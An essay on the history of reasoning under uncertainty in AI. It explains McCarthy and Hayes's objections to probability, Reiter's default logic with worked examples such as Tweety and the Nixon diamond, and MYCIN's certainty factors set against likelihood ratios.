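# From default logic to Bayesian networks in AI, and what the shift suggests about heuristic arguments

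## The problem of reasoning from incomplete information

Reasoning from incomplete information means drawing a conclusion that the known facts support but do not guarantee, and giving it up if later facts count against it. Doctors reason this way when they make a diagnosis, as do drivers who expect to be home in thirty minutes. In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence disagreed about how a machine should do it. One camp extended formal logic with default rules, which let a program assume that things are normal and withdraw the assumption later. The other camp used probability, and made it practical with graphs that encode which variables are independent. By the late 1990s, the probabilistic approach dominated work on uncertain reasoning in AI.

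The question came up again in a narrower setting when Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a theory of heuristic arguments in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument resembles a proof but gives a best guess that a further argument can overturn. They call this defeasible reasoning, a term from the logical camp, but by default they assume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and independence is a concept from probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) finds little earlier work on formalizing such estimates, so the older dispute in AI is one of the few precedents to examine.

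### Why classical logic cannot take a conclusion back

In the late 1950s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a reasoning program with two parts. A knowledge base would hold what the program knows about a subject, as sentences of formal logic, and a general-purpose reasoner would deduce answers from those sentences. Darwiche points out in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* that the design makes two separate commitments, to keeping the knowledge apart from the reasoner and to relying only on deduction. Later systems, including probabilistic ones, kept the separation, but deduction alone caused trouble as soon as people applied the design to everyday matters.

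The trouble comes from a property that logicians call monotonicity. If a set of premises implies a conclusion, adding more premises never changes that, because every premise used in the proof is still there. This is right for mathematics, where a theorem should not lapse because somebody has since proved another one.

Everyday generalizations have exceptions, so people sometimes have to retract conclusions drawn from them when they learn more. Suppose a knowledge base contains the sentences "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", which together imply that Tweety flies. Now add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly. A person drops the earlier conclusion at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* also uses Tweety to illustrate this kind of retraction. A classical reasoner keeps the conclusion, because its proof is still valid, and also derives that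 Tweety does not fly. The knowledge base is now contradictory, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence.

The obvious repair is to weaken the rule to "if a bird is normal, it flies". Penguins no longer cause a contradiction, but a reasoner told only that Tweety is a bird cannot conclude anything about flight, because it cannot prove from its knowledge base that Tweety is normal. Listing the exceptions does not help much. With "all birds except penguins fly", the reasoner must prove that Tweety is not a penguin, and the rule still needs exceptions for kiwis, ostriches and birds with a broken wing. McCarthy stated this difficulty formally in the late 1970s, and AI researchers call it the qualification problem.

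In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to be able to infer that if one person looks up another's telephone number and dials it, the two will be in conversation. They then listed seven ways this could go wrong. For example, someone may have torn the page out of the directory or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order. A programmer can write each exception into the rule but can always think of another, so the rule is never finished.

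The bird and telephone examples both call for nonmonotonic inference, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion. *Nonmonotonic Logic* (Straßer, 2025) lists medical diagnosis and the interpretation of scientific experiments among the places where people reason this way.

### Joint probability and the size of the table

A program that uses probability can assign a number between 0 and 1 to the proposition that Tweety flies, rather than asserting it, and can raise or lower that number when evidence arrives.

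To do this for several variables at once, the program needs their joint distribution, a table with one row for each combination of values and its probability. The probabilities add up to 1. Dyer's university lecture notes, *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, give a small invented example that describes creatures by three yes/no variables.

| Bird | Flies | Young | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.00 |
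| yes | yes | no | 0.20 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.04 |
| yes | no | no | 0.01 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.01 |
| no | yes | no | 0.01 |
| no | no | yes | 0.23 |
| no | no | no | 0.50 |

Addition and division are enough to answer any question about the three variables. The four rows for birds add up to 0.25, and the two rows for birds that fly add up to 0.20, so the conditional probability that a creature flies given that it is a bird, P(flies | bird), is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. Suppose the program is then given the fact that the bird is young. The two rows for young birds have probabilities 0.00 for flying and 0.04 for not flying, so the probability of flight falls from 0.8 to 0. The extra fact defeats the conclusion, as it did with the penguin, but this time without a contradiction. P(flies | bird) is still 0.8, but it no longer applies because the program now has more information about the creature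 than that it is a bird.

The difficulty is the size of the table. Three yes/no variables give eight rows and require seven numbers, since the eight probabilities must sum to 1. In general, n variables give 2^n rows and require 2^n − 1 numbers. In *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, a tutorial for AI researchers, Charniak (1991) reports the common complaint that probability needs "absurdly many numbers", and gives the count as 31 for five variables and 1,023 for ten. Thirty variables require 1,073,741,823. Darwiche notes that a program for medical diagnosis may need hundreds of variables. One hundred already require more than 10^30 numbers.

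A table over thirty variables is hard to fill in as well as to store. A doctor helping to fill it in would have to estimate the probability of, say, a patient with fever, a rash, no cough, normal blood pressure and twenty-six other specified findings. That probability is tiny, and nobody has an intuition about it. Patient records would not help much, because most rows of the table would match no patient. According to the textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation*, these problems were the main barrier to probabilistic methods in expert systems, programs built to reproduce a specialist's judgment.

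### Independence and conditional independence

The joint probability table can be specified with fewer numbers if some variables are independent. Two variables X and Y are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probability of the other, so that P(X | Y) = P(X). Equivalently, P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y). For independent tosses of thirty coins, each with its own bias, the joint table has more than a billion rows, but thirty numbers determine it, one probability of heads for each coin. The probability of any pattern of heads and tails is the product of the probabilities of the individual results.

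Outright independence of this kind rarely helps with real problems. People put variables into one model because they expect them to be related, and a symptom that was independent of every disease would be no use to a doctor. A weaker property, conditional independence, is far more common. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if learning X does not change the probability of Z for someone who already knows Y. In symbols, P(Z | X, Y) = P(Z | Y).

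*The Bayesian Network Representation* illustrates this with a company that wants to hire intelligent graduates. The company cannot observe intelligence directly. It can see an applicant's score on the SAT, the American college admission test, and the grade in one course. In the chapter's invented figures, 30 percent of applicants have high intelligence. An applicant with high intelligence has a 0.8 chance of a high SAT score and a 0.74 chance of an A in the course. For an applicant with low intelligence the chances are 0.05 and 0.20. Those five numbers imply the following:

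| What the company knows about the applicant | Probability of an A |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.36 |
| high SAT score | 0.67 |
| low SAT score | 0.24 |
| high intelligence, SAT score unknown | 0.74 |
| high intelligence and high SAT score | 0.74 |
| high intelligence and low SAT score | 0.74 |
| low intelligence, with any SAT score | 0.20 |

When the company doesn't know the applicant's intelligence, the SAT score and the grade are related. Before the company sees the score, the probability of an A is 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.36. A high score raises the probability of high intelligence from 0.30 to 0.87, which raises the probability of an A to 0.87 × 0.74 + 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.67. If the score and the grade were independent, the probability of both a high score and an A would be about 0.10, but in the model it is 0.18. The two are related only because intelligence affects both. Once the company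 knows the applicant's intelligence, the score gives no further information about the grade, and the probability of an A is 0.74 if intelligence is high and 0.20 if it is low, whatever the score.

The model here needs five numbers, while an unrestricted table would need seven. This difference is small, but it grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose there are one cause and twenty-nine effects, all yes/no variables, and the effects are conditionally independent given the cause. The model then needs 59 numbers, one for the cause and two for each effect, while the full table needs more than a billion. People can also supply numbers of this kind. A physician can estimate how often patients with pneumonia have a high fever without considering twenty-eight other findings.

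All of this requires the independence assumption to be roughly true, and whoever makes it can be wrong. The SAT score and the grade might share a second cause, such as skill at timed exams. The score would then help predict the grade even if the company already knew how intelligent the applicant was. According to the chapter, such independence statements are often only approximations of what people believe.

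### The objection of McCarthy and Hayes

The mathematics in the last few paragraphs was old by the 1960s, and some of the earliest medical diagnosis programs used it. According to *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, many AI researchers then lost interest, partly because the methods looked intractable and partly because they seemed too limited to express the structure of human knowledge.

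McCarthy and Hayes gave the best-known justification for this attitude, in a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* ranks among the most influential early ones in logical AI. They agreed that a formalism for reasoning would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every sentence in the knowledge base. They doubted that anyone knew how to do this for sentences with quantifiers ("every", "some") in a way that matched people's degree of conviction. Their other, more influential reason was that the information needed to assign the probabilities is not ordinarily available.

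McCarthy and Hayes held any formalism to a standard they called epistemological adequacy: a reasoning program should be able to express the facts that a person or machine can in practice find out. Someone may know that dialling a number usually gets through without knowing whether "usually" means 0.93 or 0.97. If a formalism requires the exact probability, this person cannot supply it.

The objection is close to decisive against a full joint table, since no expert or archive could fill in a billion rows, but it is much weaker against probability itself. Henrion and colleagues answer that a probability can express an expert's degree of belief, which the expert can state with little or no data and revise when data arrive. This seems right but incomplete, and it would not have satisfied many people at the time. Researchers built knowledge bases by interviewing specialists, and Darwiche reports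 that the specialists were uneasy about committing to numbers. Critics also wanted to know what would happen to a program's conclusions if a 0.90 became a 0.95. Even a willing expert could answer only a modest number of questions. To reduce the number of questions, researchers needed a systematic way to declare which variables were conditionally independent, and AI did not have one until the 1980s.

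McCarthy and Hayes sketched an alternative that used "probably" as a label with no number attached. If a statement normally holds and is consistent with everything else on record, the program may conclude that it probably holds. For example, a program could infer that a telephone call will probably go through, unless it had a record that the telephone system had broken down. They acknowledged that no program can check consistency in general, and they warned that the ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

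Researchers who accepted the objection had two options left. They could give up numbers and change the logic so that a program could make assumptions and retract them. Or they could keep numbers, which are convenient for weighing one symptom against another, and combine them by a rule simpler than the probability calculus, so that nobody had to supply a joint distribution. *Uncertainty in AI Systems*, the overview chapter of Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, calls the first group logicists and the second neo-calculists. Pearl belonged to a third group, the neo-probabilists, and thought that AI had given up on probability theory too early.

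## Default logic, 1980

In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue on nonmonotonic reasoning. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński credit three of its papers, by Raymond Reiter, by John McCarthy, and by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, with making the subject a field of its own. All three made precise an idea that McCarthy and Hayes had only sketched in 1969, that a program may assume something as long as nothing in its knowledge base contradicts it. Reiter's system, default logic, is the closest of the three to the way people state rules with exceptions. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter 1979), which he circulated as a report a year before the special issue, treats the conclusions of such rules as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

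### Rules and facts

A default rule has a prerequisite A, a justification B and a conclusion C, and the usual notation is A : B / C. If a program believes A, and B is consistent with everything it believes, it may conclude C. The rule that birds typically fly becomes

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

where x stands for any individual. A program that knows Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies unless it can prove the opposite. It does not have to prove first that Tweety is a normal bird, and the rule need not list any exceptions.

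A default theory combines a set D of such rules with a set W of facts, which are sentences of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some"). The facts have no exceptions, so if W contains the sentence "no penguin flies", no default conclusion can override it.

Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, distinguish default rules from statistics. Most voters may prefer Carter, but nobody would assume from this that Maureen, a voter, prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" is also a true statistic, but it describes a normal bird too, and people readily apply it to a bird they have only just heard of. Their informal test is whether "typically" sounds right in place of "most". A default rule cannot record how typical something is.

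### Extensions

As it stands, the definition is circular, because a program's beliefs include the conclusions of its default rules, but which rules apply depends on what the program believes. Reiter's solution was to guess a complete set of beliefs S, use S for all the consistency checks, and see whether the facts and rules then produce exactly S.

Formally, for any proposed set S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set of sentences that meets three conditions:

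- It contains every fact in W.
- It contains everything that follows from its own members by classical logic.
- If D contains a rule A : B / C, A is in Γ(S), and S does not imply that B is false, then C is in Γ(S).

An extension is a fixed point of Γ, meaning a set E such that Γ(E) = E. Each extension is a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold, given the facts and the rules.

Asking for the smallest set that contains the facts and respects the rules can admit beliefs that the theory gives no reason to hold, as *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) shows. Suppose a theory has no facts and one rule, "if a is consistent, conclude b". The set that contains "not a" and its logical consequences respects the rule, because a is inconsistent with the set and so the rule does not apply. No smaller set inside it respects the rule, since without "not a" the rule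 applies and b must be included. Yet nothing in the theory supports "not a". Reiter's definition rejects this set because, when S contains "not a", the facts and rules produce only logical truths, so Γ(S) differs from S.

Reiter proved that every extension consists of the facts, the conclusions of some of the default rules, and whatever follows from these. A single rule about a single bird therefore leaves only two candidate extensions to check, one with the rule's conclusion and one without it.

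| Facts | Proposed set S | Does the bird rule apply? | Γ(S) | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird | the facts alone | yes | the facts, and Tweety flies | no |
| Tweety is a bird | the facts, and Tweety flies | yes | the facts, and Tweety flies | yes |
| Tweety is a bird and a penguin; no penguin flies | the facts alone | no | the facts alone | yes |
| Tweety is a bird and a penguin; no penguin flies | the facts, and Tweety flies | no | the facts alone | no |

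In the first case, the program's only fact is that Tweety is a bird. If S contains just that fact, nothing in S contradicts flight, so the rule adds "Tweety flies" and Γ(S) is larger than S. This S is not an extension, because it leaves out a belief that the rule supports. If S also contains "Tweety flies", the rule applies again and Γ(S) equals S. This S is the only extension, so the program concludes that Tweety flies.

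Once the facts about penguins are added, they imply that Tweety does not fly, so the rule's justification fails and the facts alone form an extension. The other candidate now contains a contradiction and implies every sentence, including "Tweety does not fly", so the rule does not apply there either. Γ returns only the facts, which means this candidate is not an extension. The program drops its earlier conclusion without contradicting itself, and its designer does not have to edit the bird rule.

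### The Nixon diamond

Reiter and Criscuolo also consider a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Later writers made the man Richard Nixon and named the example the Nixon diamond. The two rules are

Quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : not pacifist(x) / not pacifist(x)

Each rule's conclusion can be in S or not, which gives four candidates. If S contains only the facts that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, both rules apply and Γ(S) is contradictory, so S is not an extension. If S also contains "Nixon is a pacifist", the Quaker rule applies, the Republican rule does not, and Γ(S) = S, so S is an extension. By the same reasoning, the facts together with "Nixon is not a pacifist" form an extension. If S contains both conclusions, it is contradictory, so neither rule applies. Γ(S) then contains only the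 facts, and S is not an extension. The theory therefore has two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

Default logic leaves open what to believe in such a case. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts anything that holds in at least one extension. If it does this sentence by sentence, it accepts both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not, so in practice it has to choose one extension and use only that one. According to Brewka and colleagues, this approach suits diagnosis and planning, where each extension may be a separate solution to the problem.

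A sceptic can still draw a conclusion when extensions conflict. In an example of Reiter's, one rule is that people normally live where their spouse lives, and another is that they normally live where their employer is. John's spouse lives in Toronto and his employer is in Vancouver. The two extensions put John in different cities, but both imply that he lives in Toronto or Vancouver. Kyburg (1988), in *Probabilistic Inference and Non-Monotonic Inference*, reaches the same conclusion from probabilities, and also agrees with the sceptic about Nixon. Knowing how common pacifism is among Quakers and among Republicans is not enough to know how common it is among people who are both.

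### Specificity by hand

Tweety caused no such conflict because "no penguin flies" was a fact. If the designer replaces it with a default that penguins typically do not fly, the two rules conflict as in the Nixon diamond. Tweety is a penguin and a bird, so the prerequisites of both rules are met. The theory has two extensions, and Tweety flies in one of them. People see no conflict. The rule about penguins is more specific, since penguins are a kind of bird, and should take priority. But the definition of an extension does not involve comparing the prerequisites of two rules, so the fact that all penguins are birds gives neither rule priority.

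Sceptical reasoning does not help because, as Poole (1990) observes in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, the broader rule applies whenever the narrower one does. A sceptical reasoner would therefore never use the narrower rule about penguins.

Reiter and Criscuolo's repair is to rewrite the broader rule:

bird(x) : flies(x) and not penguin(x) / flies(x)

If the program is told that Tweety is a penguin, the justification fails and only the extension in which Tweety does not fly remains. If it is told only that Tweety is a bird, the rule works as before. Reiter and Criscuolo call a rule of this kind semi-normal because its justification is stronger than its conclusion. In a normal rule, the two are the same sentence.

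This brings back part of the qualification problem, since the exceptions are again inside the rule. The problem is milder, because the program does not have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin. But whoever adds a default about a new subclass has to find and amend the existing rules that conflict with it. Reiter and Criscuolo acknowledged the contrast with classical logic, where adding another true sentence leaves the rest of the knowledge base correct. They suggested a maintenance program that would search for pairs of rules with opposite conclusions and prompt the designer to choose which should prevail.

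Even carefully rewritten rules can go wrong when a program has been told that one of two exceptions holds but not which. In *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, Poole gives the example of remembering that Matt has a broken arm, but not whether it is the left or the right. One rule concludes that a person's left arm is usable if nothing known contradicts that conclusion or the assumption that the arm is not broken. Another rule does the same for the right arm. Since the program has not been told which arm is broken, nothing known contradicts either "the left arm is not broken" or "the right arm is not broken" on its own. Both rules therefore apply, and the program concludes that Matt can use both arms.

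Other researchers wanted the program to work out specificity for itself. In *On the Comparison of Theories*, Poole (1985) proposed preferring whichever competing answer rests on more specific knowledge. This preference has to be added to Reiter's logic, but a program with a joint probability table doesn't need it, because it always conditions on all the information it has about the bird.

### Theories with no extension

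Semi-normal rules have a further disadvantage. A theory that contains them may have no extension, so that it supports no set of beliefs whatever.

The simplest theory without an extension has no facts and a single rule, "if A is consistent, conclude not A", which is not even semi-normal. Etherington (1983), in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, checks the two candidates for an extension. If the set lacks "not A", it is consistent with A, so the rule applies and the set should have contained "not A". If the set contains "not A", it contradicts A, so the rule does not apply and nothing supports "not A".

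Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but Etherington gets the same result from three semi-normal rules that each look harmless. The rules could describe a party where Ann comes unless Ben does, Ben comes unless Carl does, and Carl comes unless Ann does. If the proposed set contains only Ann, Ben's rule applies because Carl is not in the set, so the set is too small. If it contains Ann and Ben, Ann's rule no longer applies, so the set is too large. Every other combination is also too small or too large. Etherington could not find a natural situation that fits this pattern, and he proved that a large class of semi-normal theories without such circles does have extensions.

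Reiter proved that a theory with only normal rules always has at least one extension. A normal rule adds its conclusion if its prerequisite holds and the conclusion is consistent with the other beliefs. No later rule can undermine that conclusion, because a rule that would contradict it can no longer be applied. So one can build an extension by starting from the facts and applying any rule that meets these conditions until no rule adds anything, without ever going back. Which extension results can depend on the order. In the Nixon example, applying the Quaker rule first gives the extension in which he is a pacifist, and applying the Republican rule first gives the one in which he is not.

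Reiter had claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal. A year later, he and Criscuolo withdrew this claim for rules that interact. A designer can sometimes use only normal rules by adding that birds are typically not penguins and restricting the flight rule to birds that are not penguins. This requires that members of the larger class typically not belong to the exceptional one. The method works less well for the rule that adults are typically married, which should not apply to 21-year-olds. Few people would think to write down that adults are typically not 21.

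### Circumscription and McDermott and Doyle's logic

McCarthy's circumscription keeps classical logic but restricts the situations that a reasoner considers. The designer writes that a bird flies unless it is abnormal. The reasoner then considers only the minimal models, which are the possible situations that fit the facts with as little abnormality as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the reasoner may believe whatever is true in all of them. If the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, Tweety is normal in every minimal model and therefore flies. Nixon is an abnormal Quaker in some minimal models and an abnormal Republican in others, so it follows only that he is one or the other. McDermott and Doyle instead added an operator to the language that means roughly "it is consistent that", which turns a default into an ordinary sentence. Like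 Reiter, they used fixed points to define what follows, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians later proved equivalences between logics of this type and Reiter's. All three approaches produced unwanted conclusions, most famously in the Yale shooting example of 1986, which concerns actions over time.

### Many safe assumptions, one unsafe conclusion

Default rules include no measure of their reliability. A rule that fails once in ten cases has the same form as one that fails once in a million, and using ten rules together appears no riskier than using one. Kyburg had described the resulting difficulty in 1961 as the lottery paradox, and he later showed that it also affects the logics of 1980.

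Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one will win. For each ticket, the rule "if it is consistent that this ticket loses, conclude that it loses" seems safe. Reiter's logic then has a million extensions, each with a different winning ticket. A sceptical reasoner cannot conclude that any particular ticket will lose, although each has a 0.999999 chance of losing. A credulous reasoner may settle on an extension in which one particular ticket wins, even though there is no reason to believe that it will.

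Default logic sometimes reaches an unsafe conclusion without any conflict, because no fact implies that something must go wrong. Kyburg gives the example of a laboratory that measures blood sugar. Suppose each measurement has a 0.001 chance of being outside its permitted error, and a default rule is that measurements are typically within it. With 10,000 measurements and no known fault, the theory has one extension, in which all 10,000 are good. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This probability can't be calculated from the default theory alone, because the theory does not contain the 0.001.

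Poole doubted that the difficulty was confined to lotteries, because he had run into it while using a default reasoning program called Theorist. In his example, a knowledge base lists every kind of bird and says that birds, by default, fly, are of a certain size and nest in trees. A program that assumes Tweety flies has to infer that Tweety is not an emu or a penguin. Assuming an ordinary size rules out hummingbirds, and assuming a nest in a tree rules out sandpipers. If canaries are the only birds with no peculiarity, the program concludes that Tweety is a canary. But if the knowledge base also says that canaries are unusual in being brightly coloured, the default assumptions can no longer all be true together. In one extension, Tweety cannot fly and the other assumptions hold, so a fact about the colour of canaries stops a sceptical program from concluding that Tweety flies. People divide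 birds into kinds because each kind is unusual in some way, so large knowledge bases may well contain many cases like this. Poole admitted that how often it would happen in practice was an empirical question.

Poole also proved that no simple repair exists. One would like a default reasoner to have all of these properties:

- If p's are typically q's, and all it knows about an individual is that it is a p, it concludes that the individual is a q.
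- If it reaches two conclusions, it also accepts them jointly.
- It can handle facts of the form "at least one of these is true", along with any defaults that do not directly conflict.
- It never concludes something it knows to be false.

Suppose p's typically have each of n properties, but no individual has all n. A reasoner told only that some individual is a p would conclude that the individual has each property, and therefore all of them, which is known to be false. Every system must block some step of this inference. In credulous default logic, two conclusions can't always be accepted together, because they may come from different extensions. In circumscription and sceptical default logic, a default sometimes fails to apply to an individual known only to be a p.

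Kyburg himself openly gave up joint acceptance. Laboratory staff can believe that each of 10,000 measurements is good and also that at least one is bad, provided that nobody combines all these beliefs into one premise. People do work this way. But Kyburg admits that calculating the probabilities would be better for a plan that relies on ten measurements, each with a 0.25 chance of error, and he has no firm answer to why a larger number of smaller risks should be treated differently.

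### The cost of computing extensions

Default reasoning also takes more computation than classical logic. In propositional logic, which has no "every" or "some", deciding whether a set of sentences is consistent is already NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A program using default logic must also search for a set of rules that can apply together. Thirty rules have more than a billion subsets, and testing any one of them means solving consistency problems that are themselves hard.

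In 1992 Georg Gottlob proved that this extra difficulty is real. Deciding whether a sentence belongs to at least one extension of a propositional default theory is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP, and deciding whether it belongs to all of them is complete for the complementary class at that level. Roughly, a program that could instantly answer every classical consistency question would still face a hard search, unless several complexity classes that most theorists think are different are actually the same. These are worst-case results, and particular theories can be much easier.

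Default logic is even harder to automate when its statements can use "every" and "some". In classical first-order logic, a program that searches long enough will find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the premises. Brewka and colleagues note that no procedure guarantees even this for first-order default logic, because applying a default requires establishing that something has no proof.

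Reiter and Criscuolo already knew in 1980 that consistency checks were a serious obstacle, and they suggested a shortcut. A program would store the facts as a network, with links from "Tweety" to "bird" and from "penguin" to "does not fly", and search outward from "Tweety" for a limited number of steps. If the search did not reach "does not fly", flight would probably be consistent with the facts. A program that uses this shortcut relies on a guess about its own knowledge base as well as a guess about birds, and it can reach conclusions that the logic does not allow.

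### The case for default rules

The logicists had good reasons to accept these drawbacks. One was McCarthy and Hayes's objection that people seldom have the numbers that probabilities require. Neufeld and Horton, who are otherwise critical of default logics in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge* (1989), find the idea of jumping to default conclusions attractive because it would explain much intelligent activity without numerical distributions. A zoologist can say with confidence that birds fly and that penguins do not, without estimating any frequencies.

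Some defaults don't seem to be about frequency. A court presumes a defendant innocent however often defendants turn out to be guilty. An airline's database reports no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna because it has no record of one, and this relies on the convention that it lists every flight. Poole considers reading "birds fly" as a convention too: someone who mentions a bird without saying that it can't fly is telling the listener that it can. On this reading the lottery problem disappears, because a speaker who mentions an exceptional bird without saying that it is exceptional has broken the convention, and the remedy is to correct the knowledge base. But such a convention governs what people tell each other, so it doesn't help with a bird that the program detects directly, or with a patient whose disease nobody has yet identified.

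Designers could also write defaults one rule at a time. An expert who knows one regularity can add it to a knowledge base without first describing how every variable in the domain depends on the others, which a joint distribution requires. Because of the interactions that Reiter and Criscuolo found, a new rule may force changes to old ones, which considerably weakens this argument for defaults. The argument still holds at the start of a project, when any single rule is easy to state and read.

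The logicists' strongest point was probably that default rules extend to first-order knowledge. The bird rule covers every bird, including those the designer never heard of and the program encounters only later. This generality also matters for the frame problem, the difficulty of representing everything that an action leaves unchanged. When Fred walks into the kitchen, the colour of the walls and the positions of the chairs do not change, and a designer cannot list everything that stays the same for every action. With one default, the designer can state that whatever held before an action typically holds after it. The joint table has a fixed list of variables, so it cannot cover a new bird or another walk to the kitchen.

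## Expert systems with numbers: independence assumed but not stated

While Reiter and others gave default rules a precise meaning, most people who built expert systems attached numbers to their rules instead. Even Jon Doyle, one of the founders of nonmonotonic logic, granted in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (1983) that probabilistic rules and their variants had supported several successful applications. Bayesian networks later displaced both these numerical rules and default logic.

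The best-known system of this kind was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on blood infections and later on meningitis. Its designers wanted to avoid the independence assumptions that made probability calculations manageable, but the arithmetic they chose turned out to rely on similar assumptions, some of them stronger.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN's rules came from physicians, who hedged with phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", as Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The developers first planned to express this hedging as probabilities. Medical programs at the time often used what is now called simple or naive Bayes, which critics called idiot Bayes. It assumes that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are conditionally independent given the disease.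 According to David Heckerman, who analysed MYCIN's method at Stanford and later surveyed it in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, these assumptions made the programs practical but were often inaccurate.

MYCIN instead used certainty factors, which are numbers from −1 to 1 that rules attach to their conclusions. For example, a rule might conclude with a certainty factor of 0.7 that a microbe is *Staphylococcus* because it grows in clumps and is gram-positive (it holds the dye in a standard laboratory stain). The number measures how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. A positive factor raises belief, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the conclusion, and −1 means that it refutes it.

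If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x)

When two MYCIN rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, the second rule closes a fraction y of the gap between x and certainty. Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 combine to 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.95, in either order. MYCIN multiplied the factors along a chain of rules. It used the smallest factor when a rule required several conditions at once.

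An expert therefore had to supply only one number per rule, and nobody needed a joint probability table. In principle, a designer could also add a rule without revising the others. But many weak rules soon add up to near certainty. For example, ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each combine to 0.97.

MYCIN's developers had to fix the way it combined conflicting evidence. At first, the program combined the supporting factors, combined the opposing factors, and subtracted the opposing total from the supporting one. Eight or nine supporting rules might reach 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated conclusions below 0.2 as unknown, so this method occasionally led it to wrong conclusions. From about 1977 it divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which gives more than 0.99 in the same case.

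### Three reports from one source

A more serious problem arises when pieces of evidence are related. Heckerman gives Henrion's example of the Chernobyl disaster, in which radio, television and a newspaper each report that thousands of people have died. Suppose each report supports this conclusion with a factor of 0.6. The first two combine to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, and adding the third gives 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.936.

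Combining three factors of 0.6 into 0.936 may be reasonable if three reporters investigated separately. If all three reports repeat one telephone interview, the second and third add no evidence, and the factor should stay at 0.6. The rule gives 0.936 in both cases because its only inputs are the three factors, which contain no information about where the reports came from.

A designer could write a separate rule for each combination of reports and give it a suitable certainty factor. Three reports need only seven such rules, but many findings would need about as many rules as the joint table has rows, and certainty factors were supposed to make that table unnecessary.

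The way a designer writes the same knowledge as rules can change the result. MYCIN's developers usually split a rule of the form "A, B or C suggests D" into three rules. If all three conditions hold and each rule has a certainty factor of 0.5, the combined factor is 0.875, whereas a single rule with a factor of 0.5 would have given 0.5. Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledge the discrepancy but say that MYCIN never clearly needed a correction.

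The team argued about independence by email in February 1976. Victor Yu, a physician who was writing the meningitis rules, had divided the clinical evidence into many small rules, some with factors as low as 0.05. William Clancey doubted that Yu or anyone else could give a fact a weight that was right in every context. Adding up two findings with factors of 0.1 might be reasonable for one patient and make no sense for another. Yu replied that he had separated the premises because he believed they were independent. The program did not record that belief, so someone adding a rule later could not find it there. His colleague Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the system worse.

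### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out when the arithmetic agrees with probability theory. Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the doubt about a hypothesis H that evidence E removes, (P(H | E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H)). For evidence against H, they divided the change in probability by P(H) instead.

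This definition makes the result depend on the order of the evidence, which MYCIN's designers had wanted to avoid. Suppose H starts at a probability of 0.4, and the program receives one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. If the favourable finding comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable finding comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

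Heckerman therefore kept the properties they had wanted and looked for probabilistic quantities that have them. These quantities are all functions of the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by this ratio.

Under MYCIN's own rule, a positive factor x corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − x), so a factor of 0.6 corresponds to 2.5. Since x + y(1 − x) equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), combining two positive factors multiplies their likelihood ratios. The three Chernobyl reports together have a ratio of 2.5³, or about 15.6, which corresponds to a factor of 0.936. Someone who had given the deaths a probability of 10 percent would raise it to 63 percent. If the reports share one source, the ratio of 2.5 should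 be applied only once, which gives 22 percent.

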